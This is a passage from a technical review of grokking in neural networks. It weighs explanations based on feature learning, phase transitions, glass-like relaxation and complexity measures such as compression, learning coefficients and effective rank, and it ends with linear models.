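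They could also trigger grokking by raising the learning rate. They first trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for grokking. Raising the rate to 0.01 changed the pattern of active neurons and made the network generalise, while raising it to 0.001 had neither effect. This is strong evidence that a network can stay on the plateau simply because its features are changing too slowly. Changes in the hidden features may not explain the whole effect, though, because these networks also had weight decay on some scaling parameters, and a higher learning rate normally speeds up that decay.

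Changing the features was not always enough to make a network generalise. Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network, to a transformer and held the weight norm fixed. The transformer failed to generalise even at high effective learning rates. The rescaling had made the inputs to attention too large, so attention concentrated on too few symbols and became hard to train. Applying weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters fixed the problem.

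### Late features and efficient circuits

Much of this is compatible with the circuit account. Kumar and colleagues match the memorising circuit to lazy training and the general circuit to rich training. Varma and colleagues had to assume that the general circuit develops slowly, and lazy training gives a reason for this. Efficiency gives a reason why training later favours that circuit. The theorems of Lyu and colleagues contain both parts, since the early solution depends on the starting features and the late one on the weight norm.

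The accounts differ when the general solution needs larger weights than memorising does. Under weight decay, the efficiency argument then favours memorising. But late feature learning can still produce grokking if the starting features leave enough training error for better features to remove, as they seem to in Kumar and colleagues' polynomial example.

Ungrokking favours the efficiency explanation, because the lazy-to-rich account does not explain why a network would lose good features when the training set shrinks. Tian's version might, because removing examples can destroy the peaks of his energy function that hold the features in place. The function also does not contain λ, the strength of weight decay, so the dataset size at which a trained network starts to lose these features could be the same for different values of λ, as Varma and colleagues found. To match their result, the theory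 would have to predict that size.

The timing of internal changes is harder to explain on the lazy-to-rich account than on the circuit account. Pracher and colleagues cite an image classification study by Xingyu Zheng and colleagues in which the kernel changed substantially long before test accuracy improved. A network can evidently leave the lazy regime and still spend a long time with features that do not generalise. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures are more informative during that time, because they track the particular waves the final circuit uses, whereas a change in the kernel does not show what the network has learned. Even kernel machines can grok if they can update their features.

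An experiment could separate the two accounts more clearly by varying only how the starting norm is divided between early and late layers, while keeping the architecture, overall starting norm and weight decay the same. If laziness sets the delay, the delay should change with this division. The efficiency of the possible circuits would not change, so the dataset size at which a fully trained network ungroks should stay the same.

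## Is grokking a phase transition in the physicist's sense?

Networks trained on modular addition seem to develop orderly internal representations only when the fraction of examples used for training exceeds a fairly sharp threshold. That threshold may mark a phase transition in the physicist's sense. People also call the late jump in test accuracy during a single run a phase transition, but there is much less evidence that it is one in that sense.

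### What physicists mean by the term

In a phase transition, a small change in some setting abruptly changes the large-scale behaviour of a physical system. For example, at normal pressure, water is a liquid at 99°C and a vapour at 101°C. Physicists call the setting (here, temperature) the control parameter. An order parameter is a quantity, such as density, that distinguishes the two phases.

Size is part of the definition, because the laws of physics are smooth and only very large systems can turn smooth laws into jumps. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain this with a formula for the probability that the order parameter has the value Φ:

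p(Φ) ∝ exp(−d · S(Φ))

where d measures the size of the system and S is a smooth function that does not grow with d. Suppose that S has two equally wide low points, and that changing the control parameter moves the second from 0.01 above the first to 0.01 below it. With d = 10, the chance of finding the system in the second state rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%. With d = 1,000, it rises from about 0.005% to 99.995%.

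Physicists distinguish three kinds of change:

- **First-order transition.** The order parameter jumps. Both states exist near the transition, so they can occur side by side, and a system can get stuck in the old one, as very pure water can stay liquid below 0°C.
- **Continuous (second-order) transition.** The order parameter does not jump, but its curve has a kink or becomes infinitely steep at the critical point. Fluctuations there typically grow without limit as the system gets larger.
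- **Smooth change, or crossover.** The curve may be steep, but it stays rounded however large the system is.

A steep accuracy curve from a network of one size could come from any of these. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that grokking experiments usually have no built-in infinite-size limit. It recommends calling grokking a phase transition only if some order parameter, preferably not test accuracy, changes more sharply as width, data or computing power grows.

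The answer also depends on the control parameter. The claim could be that a network changes abruptly as training time passes, or that its final state changes abruptly when the experimenter varies the training fraction, the weight decay or another setting. Most textbook phase transitions are of the second type, since physicists let the system settle at each setting before measuring it.

### A threshold in the amount of data

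Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, gave an early physics-style account of the data boundary. Their toy network learns ordinary addition, without wrap-around. It adds the embeddings of a and b and passes the total to a decoder, which produces the answer. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8, a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also get 5 + 9 right. A network whose embeddings lie evenly spaced along a line can therefore generalise to every sum.

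Training examples with the same answer push the embeddings towards this arrangement. Take the numbers 0 to 3. The examples 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 put 1 halfway between 0 and 2, and the examples 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 put 2 halfway between 1 and 3. Together, the four examples force the numbers to be evenly spaced. With only the first two examples, the network could put 3 anywhere.

Liu and colleagues replace the real training loss with the average squared mismatch between such pairs of totals. Under this simpler loss, each kind of disorder in the embeddings decays exponentially. The slowest decay sets what they call the grokking rate, and the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/(η × grokking rate). In the example with four numbers, adding 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 to the training set doubles the grokking rate and so halves the number of steps, even though it puts no new restriction on the embeddings.

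The weight-norm accounts lack a law like this, which derives the effect of data on speed from the training set itself. But the theory matched trained networks only qualitatively, and it leaves out the decoder, so it does not describe how the network memorises.

For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that the chance that the training set fixes the line rises steeply around a training fraction of 0.4. Trained networks changed at about the same fraction. With only 55 different sums, the result cannot show whether the rise would become a true jump in a larger table. The threshold should also fall as the table grows, because the number of embeddings grows with p and the number of sums with p². A rough count of equations and unknowns suggests that about 6% of the table could be enough at p = 97.

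### Four phases on a map

Liu and colleagues also varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and sorted the runs into four phases.

| Phase | 90% training accuracy within 100,000 steps | 90% test accuracy within 100,000 steps | Gap under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

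"Towards Understanding Grokking: An Effective Theory of Representation Learning" maps training outcomes and places grokking between comprehension and memorisation. It concludes that grokking is an undesirable result of poor tuning. In a transformer trained on addition mod 53, strong dropout cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

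These phases are useful labels, but their borders depend on the chosen cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 1,000 steps to 2,000 would reclassify some grokking runs as comprehension. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same four names but counts a run as grokking if its test accuracy is still below 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. It maps the phases for tables of x^y mod m, with m between 97 and 1997. As m grew, memorisation disappeared from the map and comprehension spread, while grokking occurred mainly at intermediate sizes. A physical phase should survive as the system gets larger, so this counts against treating grokking itself as a phase.

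### A solvable model with a kink in time

In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solved some models exactly and found a transition in training time. The simplest model has one adjustable number, a threshold b, that separates positive inputs from negative ones. No input lies within ε of zero, so any threshold inside that gap classifies all possible inputs correctly.

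Suppose b starts too high. During training it moves exponentially towards a final value close to the average of the training inputs. Training error reaches zero when b falls below the smallest positive training example. Test error reaches zero later, when b enters the gap at time t_ε. Just before that,

test error ≈ constant × (t_ε − t)

and afterwards it is exactly zero. The curve has a kink but no jump, so Žunkovič and Ilievski call it a second-order transition with critical exponent 1. In a version where each class fills a D-dimensional ball, the exponent is (D + 1)/2. They also calculate the probability that a random training set leads to zero test error, and the distribution of delays. When the delay is of the slow kind in the ball model, it is inversely proportional to λ + 1/(D + 2), so weight decay shortens it.

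The kink comes from the hard edge of the data. It appears even with one weight and a few examples, so unlike a physical phase transition, it does not depend on many parts acting together. Žunkovič and Ilievski do connect it to large systems, however, by showing how to reduce learning a local rule on infinitely many inputs to a small problem of this type.

The simplest model also lacks a plateau at chance level. With ten positive training examples, the smallest typically lies about 0.1 above the gap, so test error is already down to about 5% when training error reaches zero. The late improvement only reduces test error from about 5% to zero.

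### First-order transitions and barriers

Rubin and colleagues come closest to a textbook phase transition. They add noise to the training updates and continue until the distribution of the weights stops changing, which removes time from the problem. The control parameters are the number of examples, the noise level and the width of the network. The order parameter measures how well a neuron's weights line up with a feature of the task. They find three regimes:

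1. All neurons fluctuate around weights unrelated to the feature.
2. Some neurons have lined up with the feature and others have not.
3. Nearly all neurons have lined up.

The middle regime resembles a container in which water droplets and vapour coexist. Each droplet that forms lowers the pressure of the remaining vapour, which makes further droplets less likely to form. Similarly, each neuron that lines up reduces the remaining error, which weakens the push on the others to line up. A first-order transition can therefore spread over a range of settings.

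They tested the theory on a network with 700 neurons and 150 inputs that learned a cubic function from 3,000 examples. A network with fixed features would have needed about half a million. When they scaled up the network, the inputs and the data together, the onset of learning the cubic part became sharper, at a noise level σ² of about 0.18. The definition requires this sharpening with size. For addition mod 401, they calculated that the mixed regime runs from σ² = 0.227 down to 0.175, and that the error falls by 30% across it.

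This theory describes when useful features appear, but it does not explain why test accuracy lags behind training accuracy. Rubin and colleagues say that their main approximation removes the generalisation effects associated with grokking. Their calculation for modular addition also uses the whole addition table and adds an extra penalty on the sixth power of the weights, chosen for simplicity.

A first-order transition could still cause a delay if the network gets stuck in the old state. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this in a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. From an ordinary start, the network learned both features in about ten epochs. When they started it from weights that encoded only one feature, it stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs and then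 abruptly learned the other. To do so, the network has to cross a region of higher loss, and only the noise from small-batch training can carry it across. The escape time grew exponentially with B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate, as the theory of thermal escape predicts.

But the network got stuck only because Ersoy and Wiesner put it there. Grokking times on modular addition are also too regular for this explanation. Random escapes over a single barrier should have waiting times with a standard deviation about equal to their mean. In the 60 identical runs in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delays varied by only about 19%. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks on addition mod 97 with no batch noise, and every one reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182.

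### Slow relaxation, as in glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for a barrier by measuring entropy, which they define as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. They estimated it with an algorithm that pushes the network away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited often. They applied this to a one-layer transformer, with half of the table for p = 67 as training data. Mapping the entropy for addition took 60 million updates, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours.

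They found no barrier between memorising and generalising. Most parameter settings with low training loss generalise, but AdamW first reaches the much rarer ones that memorise. The most common test accuracy at a given training loss also changed continuously with that loss, whereas a first-order transition should produce a jump. For x³ + xy² + y, which the network never learned, the most common low-loss settings did not generalise either.

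Zhang and colleagues compare memorisation to making glass. If a liquid cools too fast, its molecules freeze in a disordered arrangement, which then slowly relaxes. When the researchers held the weight norm at 30, which largely removes grokking, the network stayed close to the highest-entropy path throughout training. They also built a noisy training algorithm, WanD, to find high-entropy settings. A network trained with WanD generalised in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while its weight norm rose to about 175.

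Their claim to have overturned the first-order account is too strong. They varied training loss at a fixed training fraction, while Rubin and colleagues varied noise and data in different networks. Accuracy could change smoothly with training loss and still jump as the amount of data varies. A map with two coordinates can also fail to show barriers, because two weight settings with the same loss and accuracy may have no easy path between them.

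The comparison with glass doesn't establish why the relaxation is slow. Ritort's *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* describes a physical model that relaxes extremely slowly because very few directions lower its energy. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the delay to the tiny gradients at low training loss. Their explanation is close to earlier accounts in which weight decay slowly moves a network across a flat region, so most of the new evidence is in the entropy map. They leave quantitative comparison with real glasses to future work.

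### A test across table sizes

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test whether the change gets sharper with size. The size is the modulus p, the control parameter is the training fraction f, and the network is always the same two-layer transformer of width 128. The main experiment, on addition, covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random seeds per condition, for a total of 6,500 runs of up to 40,000 steps each.

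The order parameter measures how much of the variation in the network's internal activity lies in a few directions:

m = log(share of the top five directions / share of all the others)

The value of m is 0 when the top five directions account for half of the variation, and about 2.2 when they account for 90%. Bi and colleagues calculated m on unseen pairs and averaged it over the end of each run. As the training fraction increased, m rose visibly more steeply for larger primes.

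They then applied two standard tests. The first uses a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets are averages over the 50 seeds. U depends on the shape of the distribution of m but not on its overall scale. At a continuous transition, that shape should be about the same for every system size, so curves of U for different primes should cross at one training fraction. According to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), a missing crossing can indicate a smooth change, and a pronounced minimum in U is typical of a first-order transition.

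The other test uses the variation in m between seeds. The peak of this variation should keep growing with p at a true transition but level off at a smooth change. Bi and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve and compared them with AIC, a score that balances fit against the number of adjustable constants. A difference above 10 usually counts as strong evidence. They then repeated both tests closer to the boundary, with six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

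| | Main experiment | Denser follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction at the crossing | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference against smooth change | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Minimum of U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings did not drift significantly with p, and both AIC differences favour a transition. It is unresolved whether the transition is continuous or first-order. Results from the main experiment slightly favoured a continuous transition. In the follow-up, the negative minimum suggested a first-order one, but a first-order transition should also split the seeds into two groups near the boundary, and Bi and colleagues found only one group. Their attempts to measure critical exponents gave inconsistent results.

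The AIC result compares the growing curve with only one simple curve that levels off, which Bi and colleagues acknowledge does not represent every possible smooth change. A curve that levels off well beyond p = 397 could look much the same as the growing curve over the range tested. Both fitted curves had two adjustable constants, so the AIC difference of 16.8 depends only on fit. If each prime contributes one peak, that difference is based on six points, with squared errors about 16 times smaller for the growing curve.

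A bigger question is what happens at 0.39, because networks can learn addition from smaller fractions of the table. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked on 30% of the table for p = 113, and some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from about 16% after millions of epochs. The boundary may therefore partly separate networks that generalise within 40,000 steps from those that need longer. Mohamadi and colleagues' proof also gives reason to expect the data limit to fall as p grows, by nearly half over the range of primes in the two experiments.

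Bi and colleagues argue that a shared crossing fits a phase transition better than slow, glass-like relaxation. Repeating the experiment with runs ten times as long would help test this. If the crossing stayed near 0.39, it would probably be a property of the settled networks. If it moved to smaller fractions, slow learning would be at least part of the cause.

Bi and colleagues also found crossings for subtraction and multiplication. Their earlier estimates put the boundary at 0.411 for addition and 0.431 for multiplication. The two tasks are nearly equivalent, so the gap of 0.02 roughly indicates the uncertainty.

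No one seems to have published a rebuttal of their result as of late 2026. Chen and colleagues cite it and extend the physical analysis in a different direction.

### Can learning be gradual if the boundary is sharp?

Bi and colleagues compare networks at the end of training, so even a perfectly sharp boundary in the training fraction would not show that learning is abrupt in time. Similarly, water in a freezer at −10°C turns to ice gradually over several hours, but comparing freezers at different temperatures shows that the final state changes sharply at 0°C.

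The circuit account describes how a network changes during training with a fixed fraction of the data. Nanda and colleagues saw the general circuit grow gradually during the plateau, which is compatible with a sharp boundary in the amount of data, below which the circuit would never take over. They use the term "phase transition" for an abrupt shift during training. They speculate that grokking requires such a shift together with limited data and regularisation, since networks with plenty of data can also change suddenly without first overfitting.

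Chen and colleagues do treat training time as the control parameter, with the epoch as an inverse temperature and the squared weight norm as the order parameter. They calculated critical exponents in two ways, from measurements across runs and from a procedure that merges neighbouring neurons into blocks, and the results agreed to within 1–10%. However, neurons have no natural neighbours, so they had to arrange them in a line by how strongly they interact. The closest pairs in this line interacted only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones. They also acknowledge that the weight norm is well above zero on both sides of the supposed transition.

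*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) tracks a dimension calculated from cascades of gradients. The dimension fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it, and stayed above 1 in runs that never grokked. The analysis aligns the runs by the epoch when each grokked, so it describes the change but does not predict when it will happen.

A stronger test of abruptness in time would measure how long test accuracy takes to rise, relative to the length of the plateau before it, as p increases. If this ratio shrank towards zero, the jump would start to look like a phase transition in time. If it stayed about the same, the rise would be a smooth change that only looks sudden on a long time axis.

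## Is grokking a move from a complex solution to a simple one?

By most measures, a network that has grokked modular arithmetic is simpler than it was when it had only memorised the training data, but it is less clear that it generalises because it becomes simpler. Different measures of complexity fall at different times, some well after test accuracy has risen. In the most careful test so far, forcing a network to be simpler from the start did not reliably make it grok sooner.

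The idea is appealing because of Occam's razor, the principle that when two explanations fit the known cases equally well, the simpler one is more likely to hold for new cases. Applying this to a network requires a measure of its complexity. The number of weights doesn't work because it is the same before and after grokking. The weight norm is one candidate, but scaling up all the weights can raise it without changing any of the network's answers.

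### Compressing the network

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured a network's complexity by the size of the smallest file they could compress it into. They started from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data once the model is known.

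For addition, they trained on 20% of the table for p = 113, or about 2,554 pairs. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to write down, so the answers take about 17,400 bits in all. A network that stores them as a list has to contain all of those bits, while one that contains the rule for addition can use far fewer.

The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the network's weights. No algorithm can compute it in general, but a compressed file gives an upper limit. Compressing the raw weights is not much use, though. When DeMoss and colleagues ran them through bzip2, a standard compression program, the file size hardly changed during training, because most of the digits are noise left over from the random start and from training itself. So they threw away detail first:

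1. Approximate each weight matrix by a sum of fewer simple patterns, where that saves space.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Check that the loss has changed by less than a fixed tolerance, usually 1.
4. Compress the result with bzip2.

They searched over the settings for the first two steps and kept the smallest file, which was 30 to 40 times smaller than without the preparation. A tolerance of 1 is generous, because a network that began with almost no loss could end up giving the right answers a typical probability of only 37%. But the curves had the same shape at other tolerances.

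In transformers trained with regularisation on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, complexity rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. The result depends on the method, however, because with rounding alone the rise and fall disappeared in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction.

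They also penalised complexity directly. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values are the strengths of those patterns. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values after rescaling them to add up to 1, the spectral entropy is

H = −Σ s_i log s_i

and e^H is the effective rank. A matrix made of ten equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 10, and one that a single pattern dominates has an effective rank close to 1. DeMoss and colleagues added 0.1 × H to the loss, along with random noise in the weights and the usual weight decay. These networks grokked, and ended up with the lowest effective rank and the smallest files of all. But networks with weight decay alone grokked too, so the experiment does not show that the extra penalty was needed.

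DeMoss and colleagues conclude that the fall in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking, and that small weights and orderly embeddings are just particular ways of being simple. They support this with a theoretical bound, under which test error is unlikely to exceed training error by more than about √(K/2n), where K is the complexity and n the number of training examples. None of their networks was simple enough for the bound to guarantee anything. With 2,554 examples, a guarantee would have required a compressed file smaller than about 640 bytes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) still described earlier work as unclear on how to measure a trained network's description length, and proposed a limit on that length calculable from the training run alone.

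### Counting effective dimensions

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It has nothing to do with the strength of weight decay, which has the same symbol.

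Suppose a model has two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. When all d weights matter independently, λ = d/2, so 2λ is the effective number of dimensions. In neural networks, 2λ is usually much less than d because many changes to the weights cancel out. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's output.

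The theory is Bayesian. Instead of following one network through training, it assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, depending on how well that setting fits the data. The total probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the average training loss at the region's best point, and the formula leaves out smaller terms.

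As an invented example, suppose that a memorising solution has λ = 50, a general one has λ = 40, and both have the same loss. If n = 3,830, which is about 30% of the pairs for p = 113, then log n is about 8.25. The complexity term, λ log n, is 412.5 for the memorising solution and 330 for the general one. The difference of 82.5 makes the general solution e^82.5, or about 7 × 10³⁵, times more probable. Each reduction of one in λ multiplies a solution's probability by 3,830.

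A fairly small difference in loss can reverse the preference. A gap of 82.5 spread over 3,830 examples is 0.0215 per example. If the memorising solution fitted the data perfectly, the general one would lose its advantage once its typical probability for the right answer fell below 97.9%. Because n grows faster than log n, more data shifts the balance towards whichever solution has the lower loss.

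So the theory allows learning to move towards complexity as well as simplicity. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that must represent six features in two dimensions. As training reduced the loss, estimates of λ rose in steps, the opposite of what proponents expect during grokking. The two cases are compatible because a network on grokking's plateau has very little training loss left to reduce.

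Learning coefficients are related to compression. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that, under certain conditions, a dataset can be encoded with a code length that exceeds the ideal by about λ log n, the same term as in the free energy. They also found that Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, were harder to compress when their estimated λ was higher. This is a useful check on the estimates, though these models were not grokking.

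### Estimates of λ in networks that grok

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so researchers estimate it by taking noisy training steps from the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. A small rise means that many nearby weight settings are almost as good, so λ is low.

The clearest difference between the two kinds of solution comes from a hackathon project by Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. In networks that had learned addition modulo p, the estimated learning coefficient grew in proportion to p. In networks that had memorised a random table, it grew roughly as p², and for p up to 25 it matched the number of memorised answers almost exactly, apart from a constant. Among the networks that had learned addition, the estimate hardly depended on how many frequencies they used. At the largest prime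 tested, runs with four to seven frequencies had estimates within about 10% of each other.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated λ throughout the training of networks with 1,024 squaring neurons on addition mod 53, from 100 random starts. They used only the training data, yet on average the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased. It kept falling after accuracy had levelled off. An estimate of the curvature of the loss also peaked before the jump in accuracy and then fell, but it later rose again, which suggests that λ and flatness are different quantities.

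They also derived formulas for λ in these networks, but the formulas support their account less well than the curves do. With K neurons, λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for the memorising solution, and K(3p − 1)/2 for the general one. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, that is about 2,800 to 27,100 for memorising and about 80,900 for the general solution, which would make the general solution more complex. The figures are not really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that the general value would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct neurons. But their measured λ kept growing in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob found a much weaker dependence on network size.

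Estimates made during training need particular caution. Panickssery and Vaintrob warn that theirs were sensitive to the settings of the noisy steps and had no exact theoretical meaning, because the method assumes the network has reached a minimum. A reader of their post pointed out that the estimate rose more steeply around the time test loss began to fall, and that falling training loss could explain the steeper rise.

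Estimates of λ can be misleading even for simple models. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ for polynomials of degree d and got less than the expected value of about d/2. The shortfall more likely comes from the estimation method or from having only 500 data points than from the paper's suggested cause, that different polynomials can coincide on a limited range of inputs. Two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. In a footnote, Lakkapragada mentions that a wide network meant to represent memorisation had a lower λ than a simple wave-based model meant to represent generalisation. The two models had different architectures, so a lower λ may only be informative when comparing solutions within the same architecture.

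### More data is not more training

The free energy formula describes how the preferred solution changes as the number of training examples grows. During grokking that number is fixed, and the network trains on the same pairs repeatedly. Proponents have offered three ways to connect the formula to grokking despite this difference.

Chen, Lau and colleagues propose that behind each sudden change during training is a corresponding change in the Bayesian probabilities as the number of training samples, n, grows. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their toy model fits it, but they still present it as a hypothesis.

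Cullen and colleagues make a more modest claim. They use λ to say which solution is preferable on a fixed dataset, while the training dynamics determine when the network reaches it. To justify using λ, a Bayesian quantity, they cite work showing that training with noisy steps of constant size can roughly sample from a Bayesian distribution, but they concede that a complete theoretical connection is still missing. Noise also can't be essential to generalisation, since the networks that Chen, Wang and colleagues trained without batch noise all generalised.

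The third proposal, from Zhang, Shen and colleagues' *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), is that grokking is a spontaneous simplification of the network. Their measurements are of some interest regardless of the theory. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic mod 97 and sorted the weights of each layer into four equal-sized bins, so that shrinking all the weights together would leave each one in the same bin. They then cut the matrices into 4-by-4 blocks and scored each pattern by how rarely very small computer programs produce it. This score stayed high while the network memorised, then dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. By the end of training, they could bypass the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no effect on accuracy.

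To explain the drop, they built a simpler learning machine with an explicit penalty of β log n for every non-zero weight, and suggested that in a real network n stands for an "effective" sample size that grows with training. In this machine the two solutions have free energies of roughly

F_memorising ≈ βp² log n

F_general ≈ nε + βp log n

where ε is an error that the general solution has not yet removed. Zhang, Shen and colleagues say that memorising wins while n is small and the general solution wins once n is large. With a fixed ε, their formulas imply the reverse, because nε eventually outgrows any multiple of log n. The general solution can take over late only if ε shrinks during training, and then the shrinking error explains the switch, not the growing n. The group does say that the effective sample size is a heuristic and that it did not derive the machine from the way real networks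 train.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy can predict the length of the delay. Grokking occurred in 168 of 500 networks trained on 40% of the table for p = 53. For these 168, Lakkapragada compared the change in free energy between memorising and generalising with the logarithm of the time between the two. There was a slope, but the points were widely scattered around it. Lakkapragada also states the hypothesis with inconsistent signs, so even the slope's direction is hard to interpret. A second test, on the toy model that Chen, Lau and colleagues used, was inconclusive.

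One might expect a weak relationship. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, but it does not turn into graphite on any human timescale because the rate depends on the barrier between the two states. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

### Does the network become simpler first?

If simplification causes grokking, it should begin before test accuracy rises. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* by tracking the effective rank of the weights that feed the neurons in one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the table for p = 97. All 29 networks that grokked had memorised their training pairs within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. Effective rank typically began to fall about 1,900 steps before a network reached 95%, when test accuracy was already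 around 34%. It fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95%, however late that was.

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports an even longer delay, with the effective rank of the embeddings still falling for tens of thousands of steps after the network had generalised. In one set of runs, the rank was about 48 at the jump and about 12 at the end, so measuring it at the jump would have greatly overestimated the complexity of the final solution. Adding layer normalisation to a transformer cut the share of the compression completed by the jump from 87% to 25%, so the timing depends partly on the architecture.

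*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports the opposite order. In all ten runs, the spectral entropy of the network's internal activity, not its weights, fell below about 61% of its maximum before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. But the paper counts a network as generalising only when it reaches 99% test accuracy, so entropy could have crossed the 61% level after accuracy began to climb. Entropy also fell in simpler networks that never grokked, so the fall is at best a necessary condition for grokking in these experiments.

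The way researchers measure complexity can make a network seem to simplify when it hasn't. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network with one layer of 128 squaring neurons and asked how many patterns in its first weight matrix they had to keep. To preserve its accuracy, they needed about 110 around the time it generalised and only 65 some 7,500 steps later. To keep its outputs within 10% of their original values, they needed about 122 both before it generalised and at the later point. The network had become more confident, so they could remove more patterns before an answer changed, but it was still using about as many as before.

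Timing alone cannot establish causation, so Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank of a matrix from the start by writing it as a product of two smaller matrices. The product form itself changes training, so the control networks used it without the rank limit. The finished transformers used only about 13 patterns in the neurons' input weights and 8 in the embedding, so most of the limits were high enough to allow the solution.

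| Rank limit | Neuron inputs: runs that grokked | Average step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

These numbers are noisy because each setting had five runs, and the averages include only the runs that grokked. Still, there is no sign that a lower rank helps. In the network of squaring neurons, a penalty lowered the effective rank well before the jump but delayed grokking from about step 12,700 to step 16,200. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause.

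That conclusion may be too broad. A limit imposed from the first step also restricts the network's search, and DeMoss and colleagues had already suggested that a network may need a large capacity during training to find a simple solution. If so, a network could need the spare patterns early on and still generalise because of later pressure to drop them. The nuclear norm penalty that Notsawo and colleagues used instead of weight decay applies such pressure, and it did produce grokking.

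## Do the explanations hold for other learners and for larger models?

No single explanation covers every learner that groks. Linear models, Gaussian processes and kernel machines can all start to generalise long after fitting their training data, and none has circuits in the usual sense. Larger transformers also grok if they train on the same invented facts hundreds of times. It is much less clear whether language models grok in ordinary training, where they see most text only once or a few times.

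### Linear models

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) solves one of the simplest cases exactly. A linear model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher, from n examples. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. The student trains by plain gradient descent on squared error. It has no hidden layer, so it has no internal features to learn.

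Let D be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. Then

test loss = Σ D_i²

training loss = Σ ν_i D_i²

where D_i is the part of D along direction i, and ν_i measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Training shrinks D_i at a rate proportional to ν_i. If the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, the student learns that direction slowly. The remaining error there barely shows up in the training loss but counts fully in the test loss, so the test loss falls more slowly.

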